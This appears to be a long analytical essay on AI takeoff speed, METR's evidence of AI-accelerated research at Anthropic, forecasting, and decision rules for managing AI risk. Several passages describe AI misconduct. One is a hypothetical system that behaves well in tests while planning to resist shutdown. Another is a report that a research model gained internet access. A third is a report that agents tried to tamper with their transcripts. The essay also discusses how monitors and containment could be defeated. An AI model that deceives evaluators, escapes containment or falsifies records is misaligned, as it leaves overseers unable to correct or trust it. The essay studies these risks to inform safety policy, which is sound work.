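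Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028. A model can generate its own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but progress in biology may have to wait for slow laboratory work. Some research tasks may be hard to automate and delay all the others. A large training run can also take three months or more, no matter how capable the researchers are.

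### How long each round takes

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the standard model mishandles this last obstacle. In its equation, every improvement feeds back into research immediately, but an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time.

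In an extreme example, software starts at level 1 and its growth over a three-month round equals the square of its level. If improvements fed back continuously, the level would become infinite after three months. If they take effect only at the end of each round, the level reaches 2 after three months, then 6, 42 and 1,806 in the following rounds, and passes 3 million after 15 months. So a fixed generation time keeps the level finite, but it still allows growth that most people would call an explosion.

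Growth could become infinite only if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, and the first doubling in speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, and the total never exceeds four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the doubling time could keep shrinking in this way. If no doubling could take less than three months, the computers would settle into four doublings a year.

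*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) keeps the continuous equation but improves it by separating the returns to making AI researchers cheaper to run from the returns to making them more capable. It then combines the two into a single figure, r*. An explosion occurs if and only if r* is above 1. If r* is 1.5, every additional 1% of cumulative research raises the growth rate by 0.5%. In a model like this, growth that keeps accelerating also becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord argues that if generation times have a lower limit, growth can accelerate without ever becoming infinite.

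*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) is closer to Ord on this point. Its model includes the delay before an improvement makes research more productive, the share of the gain that survives the development process, and the growing difficulty of further improvements. The strength of the self-improvement loop can therefore change as AI advances. If a company builds a better AI researcher but spends months checking it before using it, much of the potential speed-up disappears.

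A takeoff can be dangerously fast without infinite growth, so Ord's argument matters in practice because of the time each round takes. If each round has to take three months, people get a chance to test a new system every three months, but that chance is much less useful if every system is enormously more capable than the last.

### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, is the most detailed outside evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records of test scores, computing power,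 staff numbers and AI use, but did not try out Anthropic's unreleased models.

For the main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

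When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. A second is that other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Based on all their evidence, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. Progress might have accelerated less on work that is harder to specify and grade.

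METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Staff at Anthropic disagreed about the share, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), and METR said it had no decisive evidence. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased the computing power for its training runs faster than before, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. That is plausible, because AI progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures, and the apparent cause was a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering.

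Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that might help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways. A reader who trusts METR's judgement has some reason to be more confident than the published numbers justify, but a reader who doesn't has only the range of 1.1 to 2.9 to go on.

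Even if a doubling were well established, we could not tell from it whether r is above 1. Suppose AI suddenly made a company's researchers four times as productive but then gave them no further boost. Progress would speed up at once, then slow as good ideas became harder to find. To learn whether the loop sustains itself, forecasters have to see whether the pace keeps rising, and METR has only one year of data since the acceleration began.

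### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the hidden evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she infers from the doubling what AI must be doing for researchers.

AI progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software, and training runs did not start growing faster. So if the overall pace of progress doubled, software progress must have sped up by more than that, perhaps by 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain.

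Finding better software takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which in her simple model means that progress rises with the square root of labour when computing power stays on its old path. AI would then have to multiply labour by four to double software progress and by nine to triple it. She settles on a multiplier of roughly ten, equivalent to every researcher doing ten days' work in one, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

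If this acceleration compounds, Cotra concludes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The tenfold figure depends heavily on how labour and computing power are weighted. With equal weights, a software speed-up of 2.5 times requires a little over six times as much labour, before any allowance for the easy ideas. It would require about 21 times as much if labour had a weight of 30%, and less than four times as much if labour had a weight of 70%. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to her estimate. But that figure comes from informal polls on the company's messaging system, to which METR gave little weight.

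The square root also makes compounding harder. If AI multiplied labour by ten again while computing power stayed on the same path, software progress would become only about 3.2 times faster, and less after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. A large increase in labour today is evidence that AI is very useful to researchers, but it also means labour is a fairly inefficient way to speed up progress when computing power is scarce.

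Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that growth in computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. METR had ruled out only faster growth in training runs as a cause. If Anthropic had twice as much computing power for experiments as it would have had on its old trend, Cotra's formula would require about three times as much labour instead of six.

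Tadepalli also objects to the last part of the extrapolation, because AI that is superhuman at AI research might still lack the data to become superhuman at medicine, diplomacy or war. METR's findings concern only the automation of research, so they shouldn't change the mind of someone who already expected AI to become superhuman at AI research but not in those other fields.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, one of Chan's co-authors, thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating (*Updates from METR report*, Davidson, 2026). A doubling of the pace shows that shortages of computing power did not stop AI labour from helping in 2026, which contradicts the most pessimistic economists. Such shortages might still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson had always found more plausible.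 This seems the best reading of the evidence, and it makes a fast takeoff more likely without making the naive extrapolation a sound forecast.

### The forecasting record

For a long time people could argue about takeoff speed only from analogies and general principles. Hanson and Yudkowsky did so in 2008, and in 2021 Yudkowsky debated Christiano, who expected weaker AI systems to transform the economy well before superintelligence. Neither debate ended in agreement. In November 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Christiano said that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so a takeover that soon would probably count as fast by Christiano's earlier definition.

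Surveys of AI researchers have produced unstable forecasts. In 2022, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2060. When they repeated the survey in 2023, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers should have been close, but the change of wording moved the forecast by 69 years. These surveys are reasonable evidence of how AI researchers feel about the future, but poor evidence of when machines will reach these abilities.

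Forecasters who study AI progress for a living have recently tended to underestimate it. In January 2026, Cotra's middle estimate was that by the end of the year the best AI would be able to complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best model then managed tasks of about five hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, though this measurement was very rough, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she judged her forecast much too conservative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had similarly expected AI research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

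The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which an intelligence explosion occurs in 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped write the scenario, compare it with METR's findings in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate that AI was already speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. This is a success for a forecast that many people thought extreme, but it concerns an early stage, and the scenario's most dramatic predictions are still in the future.

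The same forecasters had moved away from their scenario. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. In November all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They were right to respond to new evidence, but people should not plan around the exact date when a single assessment, with most of its best evidence hidden, can move a forecast by a year or more.

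Forecasters also can't correct for the recent pattern just by expecting everything sooner. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and an earlier date would have been even further off.

### Why behaviour is harder

People who disagree about takeoff speed can often say what would change their minds. For a small study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would make as much progress as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the median expert gave 20.5% and the median superforecaster 18%, which closed most of the gap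 between the two groups.

The superforecasters and experts remained far apart on the consequences. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving of the world's energy use in one year. The median superforecaster put each below 0.5%, and the median expert put each above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to suppose that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast, but the gap between them remained. With only 18 participants, the exact figures mean little, but the pattern suggests that agreeing about speed does little to reduce disagreement about danger.

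This is partly because forecasters have a scale for measuring progress but no agreed scale for dangerous behaviour. Developers can track how much computing power it takes to reach a given test score, and the growth model converts that into a doubling time. Testers can count a model's misaligned answers, but models with similar counts can behave very differently. No accepted theory predicts how a model's honesty or obedience will change when it becomes ten times more capable, either.

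Takeoff speed is easier to forecast than behaviour, but by less than the equations imply. Computing efficiency has a natural unit, but Ord points out that intelligence has none, because people do not agree on what it is. Benchmarks can serve as a proxy only while the best models still fail some of the problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. If AI solved all the benchmark problems during a takeoff, people would lose their best gauge of its speed when they most needed it.

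Speed and behaviour also differ in their warning signs. Unless progress jumps suddenly, it has to become twice as fast before it becomes ten times as fast, so someone who is watching gets some notice, though outsiders find it harder to watch. In August 2026 Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR, working from the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR later judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had by then crossed an early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy.

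Dangerous behaviour might appear without warning. Suppose an AI system has goals that conflict with its developers' intentions and would need to be four times as capable to stop them from switching it off. If its capability doubles every six months, it has a reason to behave well for a year. Its test results during that year could match those of a safe system. Nobody knows whether training will produce systems that plan like this, but if it does, a longer record of good behaviour would not reveal them.

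The two uncertainties also make each other worse. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, the hidden year in this example would shrink to about five weeks, and an annual safety review would span about ten years of progress at today's pace. AISI published its investigation 87 days after its security team noticed the unusual data transfers. At ten times the pace, AI would have advanced in those 87 days by as much as it now does in more than two years. The investigators might have understood the old model perfectly but had little idea whether their explanation applied to its replacement.

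Automation could weaken people's ability to correct mistakes in another way. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they will lose chances to spot problems and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system that helps to build its successor could pass on its faults. AI might also speed up safety research, and in computer security defenders might work as fast as attackers. But when a safeguard depends on the physical world, speed helps the threat more than the safeguard. AI could help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus would spread by itself while people were still manufacturing the vaccine.

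A slow takeoff would remove many of these problems, because investigators could finish their work before the next system arrived and legislators could read the results. But it would not make behaviour predictable. Researchers did not foresee emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered before the acceleration that METR measured. They could publish it, and other researchers could spend the following year working out why it happened, because the models they were studying were not yet powerful enough for the misalignment to do much harm.

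## How to decide and manage risk without reliable probabilities

AI developers and governments must decide what to do about superintelligence before anyone can reliably forecast how fast it will develop or how it will behave. People have faced similar choices about the climate, new medicines and nuclear power, and economists and philosophers have devised rules for making them. These rules support some of the same precautions but differ on whether to delay development.

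### Three choices in three possible worlds

Suppose a company is ready to build a superintelligence. The company can proceed at once, proceed with the best safeguards available, or delay for several years while researchers look for better ones. The system might be safe by default, dangerous unless the company uses today's safeguards, or so dangerous that those safeguards would fail. The table gives made-up values for each result, where 0 is the world as it is now and −100 is a catastrophe.

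| Choice | Safe by default | Today's safeguards work | Today's safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 8 | 8 | −100 |
| Delay | 4 | 4 | −20 |

A safe superintelligence would bring 10 units of benefit. Safeguards reduce this by 2, and delay reduces it by 6 because people have to wait for the benefits. If today's safeguards would fail, delay gives researchers a chance to find better ones. The value of delay in that case, −20, is the average of the outcomes if they succeed and if they fail.

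Expected value is the average result, weighted by probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous but today's safeguards work. If the chance that they fail is 1%, the average is about 7 for proceeding with safeguards, 4 for delay and −13 for proceeding without safeguards. If the chance that they fail is 30%, the averages are about −24, −3 and −45. Delay has a higher average than proceeding with safeguards once the chance of failure passes about 5%, so someone who can only put that chance between 1% and 30% can't choose between them. They can still reject proceeding without safeguards, which would have the best average only if the system were more than 54 times as likely to be safe by default as to be dangerous but controllable.

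Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. The worst outcome is −100 with or without safeguards but −20 with delay, so someone who follows maximin will delay, even if the chance that safeguards fail is one in a million. In that case, they almost certainly give up 4 units to avoid an average loss of less than a ten-thousandth of a unit.

Like the principle of indifference, maximin has the weakness that its result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we average over whether the research succeeds (a 77% chance of 4) or fails (a 23% chance of −100), the worst outcome of delay is about −20. If we list success and failure as separate worlds, the worst outcome of delay is −100, the same as for the other choices, and maximin no longer favours any of them.

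Robust choice means picking an option that is acceptable in most of the worlds people can't rule out. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a version in which analysts simulate each option in many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. In the table, the most robust option depends on the worst outcome people will accept. If they want at least 5 units of benefit, proceeding with safeguards is acceptable in two worlds, proceeding without them in one, and delay in none. If they will accept anything no worse than −20, delay is acceptable in all three worlds, and proceeding with safeguards is still acceptable in only two. Better forecasts would not settle which threshold to use, because that depends on people's values.

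Over the range of probabilities used here, none of these rules favours proceeding without safeguards, partly because the safeguards in the table reduce the payoff only slightly and sometimes work. The case for delay assumes that delay does not itself cause a catastrophe. If a careless rival used the time to build an unsafe system, delay could also lead to the −100 outcome, and the company would face the complex cluelessness that Greaves described.

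### Weak and strong precaution

Many laws and treaties contain a precautionary principle, a rule that lack of proof of harm is no reason to withhold protection from serious harm. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They can still reject a measure that would cost too much. Under a strong version, nobody may go ahead with an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe.

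Brundage's call for safety research needs only the weak version. The *Statement on Superintelligence* comes close to the strong one, since it would prohibit development until scientists broadly agreed it was safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that weak versions of the precautionary principle are sensible but give very little guidance, and that strong versions forbid every option. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and the smoke kills people. Since nobody can prove that the ban is harmless, the strong principle rules out the ban as well as the power station. It would also rule out delaying superintelligence, because people might die whom new medicines would have saved, or a less careful country might build it first. Sunstein thought people miss this because they concentrate on some risks and overlook others. For example, the victims of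 a new machine are easier to picture than patients who die of a disease it would have cured.

Defenders of precaution reply by restricting the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm. Sunstein himself supported extra protection against such harms, provided governments also count its costs. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), using conditions from John Rawls. Under this rule, people should follow maximin only if they lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and cannot accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes the threats of Pascal's mugger.

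This answers Sunstein when delay has ordinary drawbacks and the alternative might end in extinction. But people differ over how much they care about the gains. A patient with two years to live cares a great deal about how soon a cure for cancer arrives, while a healthy thirty-year-old may not mind waiting an extra ten years. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery is most persuasive for people like that patient. The restricted principle also gives no guidance if both choices might lead to the same catastrophe. If a rival might build an unsafe superintelligence during the delay, someone has to judge whether that is more likely than a disaster at home, which requires at least a rough probability.

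### When it pays to wait

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave an early account of it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If a government leaves a valley alone this year, it can still build a dam there next year, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. Waiting is worth more when people can't undo a step and expect to learn something useful by waiting.

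Suppose there is a 4% chance that today's safeguards fail. Using the values in the table, proceeding with them at once is worth 3.7 units on average, and a long delay is worth 3.0. Now suppose a one-year study would reveal whether the safeguards work, but waiting for it would reduce the value by one unit. The company would proceed after a good result and delay after a bad one, for an average of 5.9 units. If the company waited the year, learned nothing and then proceeded anyway, the average would be only 2.7.

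A company would not need the study if it could reverse a catastrophe, because it could start the system and switch it off if the safeguards failed. But waiting is also irreversible for anyone who dies in the meantime. Option value therefore does not always favour delay, though it does favour a short wait to answer a definite question over an indefinite wait in the hope of learning something useful.

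In July 2026, AI company employees asked the American government to help build tools for a slowdown, an option that doesn't yet exist. According to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), they included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and some of Anthropic's co-founders, but no chief executives. Such tools are more useful if they are built before a takeoff begins, because a government that first has to invent a way to count chips or inspect data centres may not finish in time.

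### When the worst outcomes dominate

Climate economics has a closely related problem. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens to a cost-benefit calculation when people are unsure how bad the worst outcomes could be.

Scientists have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. The true spread may be larger than their estimate, and allowing for this means giving extreme outcomes more probability than an ordinary bell curve would. The probability then falls only slowly as the outcomes get worse, which statisticians call a fat tail.

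Weitzman combined this with the standard economic assumption that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Suppose each tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit worth 100 times as much. If each further tenfold fall is 1,000 times less likely than the one before, it adds a tenth as much to the expected value of an extra unit, and the total stays finite. If each is only 50 times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. On assumptions like these, people should give up almost anything now to guarantee themselves a little more in the worst futures.

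Weitzman did not recommend doing that. Setting a limit on how bad the worst outcome could be can make the calculated answer finite, but the answer then depends heavily on a limit that nobody knows how to choose. His result, called the dismal theorem, is mainly a warning against trusting a precise cost-benefit figure that leaves out the extremes.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It fails if the probability of outcomes falls fast enough as they become more extreme, or if there is a limit to how much an extra unit of consumption can be worth to someone who has almost nothing. Without such a limit, people would also be willing to pay almost any price to remove a minute chance of a deadly asteroid strike, and nobody behaves like that. Nordhaus also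 argued that a climate catastrophe would require both a bad climate response and a failure of policy, because governments could cut emissions faster as bad news came in.

Nordhaus's conditions matter for superintelligence because if we count only people now alive, extinction is a finite loss, as it is in the table, and the expected loss can't be infinite. A milder version of Weitzman's point still holds, because the calculation depends mostly on the probability that people know least about. Changing the chance of failure from 1% to 30% lowers the average for safeguards from about 7 to −24, while raising the benefit of success by half adds at most 4. Counting every possible future life as well makes the possible loss much larger and brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging.

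Nordhaus's argument about correcting course applies less well to a fast takeoff. The climate changes over decades, so voters and legislators can see a bad trend and respond. In a four-month takeoff, they might have only one or two chances to notice that something is wrong.

### Planning with scenarios and triggers

Decision rules compare existing options. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to create more options. The report recommends treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, instead of arguing about exact probabilities. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They ask whether it is plausible, serious and difficult to handle. Deciding whether it is plausible still requires a judgement about probability, but only a rough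 one.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to say how a policy would change the outcome. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a new law would lower it to 10% or raise it to 30%. Two people who accept the same forecast may still choose different policies because they face different constraints or weigh security and innovation differently.

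Governments can wait to help displaced workers until they see jobs disappearing, but they should base the timing of safety and security measures on what AI can do, without waiting for it to do damage. Sarma and colleagues recommend fixing triggers in advance, meaning observable events that would force people to reconsider their plans. Their examples include AI that can complete weeks-long software projects on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research. If either happened, a planner who had assumed that advanced AI was decades away would have to revise that assumption.

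An agreed trigger makes bad news harder to explain away, but only if someone can measure whether it has been met. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. A trigger can therefore fail because its test has become too easy to register further progress, even as the danger grows. Sarma and colleagues recommend watching several indicators in real time, more like financial traders than annual reviewers. They also concede that if advanced AI arrives within one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect, much of this preparation may come too late.

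### Promising both safety and speed

A government might try to limit both the danger from AI and the delay to its development. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has suggested capping the existential risk from each leading AI company at, for example, 1% a month. It also estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) worked out what a government would have to know to promise both that the risk will stay below a ceiling and that progress will be delayed by no more than a year.

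Gan's model uses a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. Adding up the hazard over time gives a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−*H*)

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. Part of the hazard comes from having a powerful model in use, so this part accumulates every month. The rest comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A pause removes the danger of advancing but leaves the danger from models already in use.

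The worked example starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, developers need 18 months from there to reach AI that beats the top human experts at virtually every mental task, and the chance of catastrophe on the way is 75%. Both numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements, which Gan used as inputs. With no protection, the hazard from the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it about 5.8 times (2^5.8 ≈ 57). If the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and getting down to the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months.

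A delay of up to a year would give the company at most 30 months in all. Since 17.2 months is about 57% of that, the company can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the example assumes.

The company needs somewhat more than 57%, because it also needs time and computing power to develop the AI. Gan proposes that the company spend the early months on safety research, while its supply of chips keeps growing, and then follow its original development path. If computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late has four times as much, so it can follow that path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest for safety research. This plan works if safety research is productive enough to exceed the 57% minimum by about a fifth. At that level, one version leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose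 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

Like maximin, Gan's guarantee has to hold in the worst case that the government can't rule out. But no one has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so no government can yet honestly promise both the ceiling and the deadline. The ceiling would also require outside assessors to say whether the hazard was above or below 1% a month, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any known method can justify such a number. A government could instead require companies to devote a fixed share of their computing power to safety research. Inspectors would then need to know only what the chips were doing, but the risk could turn out higher or lower than intended.

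Rivals complicate the choice further. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which only the leading country adopts a monthly risk ceiling. This lowers that country's own risk but raises the world's, because its rival can catch up just when AI is most dangerous. If both countries pause, they avoid this, but only while each could still respond in time if the other cheated.

That time shrinks during a pause. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep installing chips, so after two years the follower could secretly catch up in less than six months. As the catch-up time shrinks, the countries have to monitor each other more closely, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's example this happens after about 19 months, or after about 32 if monitoring costs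 half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement isn't worthwhile even at the start. An agreement that also limited the number of new chips would presumably last longer. The dates depend on assumed payoffs and are not forecasts, but the example gives a good reason to doubt that "delay" can have the same value in a table however long the delay lasts.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for an early sign of an intelligence explosion. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and continuing the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further.

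Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. If more chips and better methods together would normally give developers the equivalent of 9 times as much computing power in a year, they would have to get about 81 times as much. The comparison has to allow for the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had seen without much help from AI, so an ordinary good year wouldn't count.

The word "expects" matters because a test of a finished model reflects research the company did months earlier. If Anthropic waited for several new models to confirm a faster trend, the systems it wanted a warning about might already exist. But outsiders can check an observation more easily than an expectation.

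Anthropic publishes regular risk reports. METR (2026), an outside organization, reviewed the section on automated research in the February report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, because it found that the report did not give enough. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

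Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August and still rated the risk from automated research as low. According to one reader's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was now less sure of that rating because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned systems in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release a more powerful internal model but was not slowing development in general.

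The public version put the acceleration below the factor of two. In the private version, Brinsa reports, Anthropic added that it "seems plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR thought that the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed the threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning. METR also reported that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. This makes the public wording defensible, but it hid how close the judgement was.

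Anthropic's account then changed twice in about two weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus the company filed to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in a document about its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

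The trigger worked as intended in one respect, because Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold without waiting for proof from a current model. But according to Zinner, the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had withheld some of its forecasts from the published version of METR's assessment. Anthropic writes the threshold, holds most of the evidence and decides whether the evidence meets it. It can also revise the threshold, which limits how tightly the trigger can bind it. It reworded the threshold in April 2026, though it described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy.

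Meeting the threshold leads to closer scrutiny but does not require Anthropic to slow or stop development. The company plans to record all critical AI development work, use AI to search those records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models, pursue ambitious security research, and test its models for hidden faults. The policy sets a higher standard for the whole industry, which includes a strong argument that developers have not trained dangerous goals into their models, even by accident. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone, because if careful companies paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that effectively slowing AI development would "likely be a good thing".

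### OpenAI's pause

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described how it paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company wanted to repair the failed safeguard before continuing, and it did not need a forecast of superintelligence to justify the pause.

When OpenAI resumed, it cut its most advanced training off from the live internet and set its strongest models to test the containment continually. It also built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which is much faster than asking engineers to find and shut down each job separately. But before that order, someone or something has to notice the problem and decide that it is serious. A model could send a stolen password in under a second, and stopping the model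 would not get the password back.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The people who want to expand a model's use must therefore argue that it is safe enough. The stages also let a company gather experience with a model before using it more widely, provided the model is not already dangerous at the research stage.

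The pause shows that a leading company can stop work for eleven days and resume. It is weaker evidence that companies could pause for a year, when rivals might catch up and investors would object. The pause also depended on people discovering a failure that did limited harm. A plan that waits for such failures will work only if we survive the first serious one.

### Which safeguards need a prediction

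A safety case usually requires some prediction of behaviour. In its August report, Anthropic argued that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affected a model's behaviour across many situations. It based this partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the current ones. It acknowledged, among other weaknesses, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. Those weaknesses would be far more serious in a safety case for superintelligence, because developers would have no experience of a comparable system.

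A developer can avoid having to predict what a model will do by showing that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Anthropic's policy allows early arguments about sabotage to rely heavily on this. But the argument weakens with every improvement in the model, and it is by definition least convincing for a superintelligence.

Other safeguards only have to detect a problem and respond to it. A smoke alarm works without anyone predicting which appliance will catch fire, and a monitor can stop a model from deleting files without anyone predicting what would lead it to do so. Anthropic combines monitors that examine a model's actions afterwards with measures that can block an action before it takes effect. Checking afterwards is enough if people can undo the damage, for instance by restoring the files from a backup, but an action such as releasing a virus has to be blocked before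 it happens.

Detection and response still require assumptions about what a system can't do. The people monitoring it must be able to recognise harm, and the system must be unable to disable the monitor or falsify the records. OpenAI's agents had already tried to tamper with their transcripts. Keeping a model off the internet similarly relies on the assumption that its developers haven't overlooked another way out. An engineer may find it easier to defend such an assumption about a particular cable or lock than one about the model's goals.

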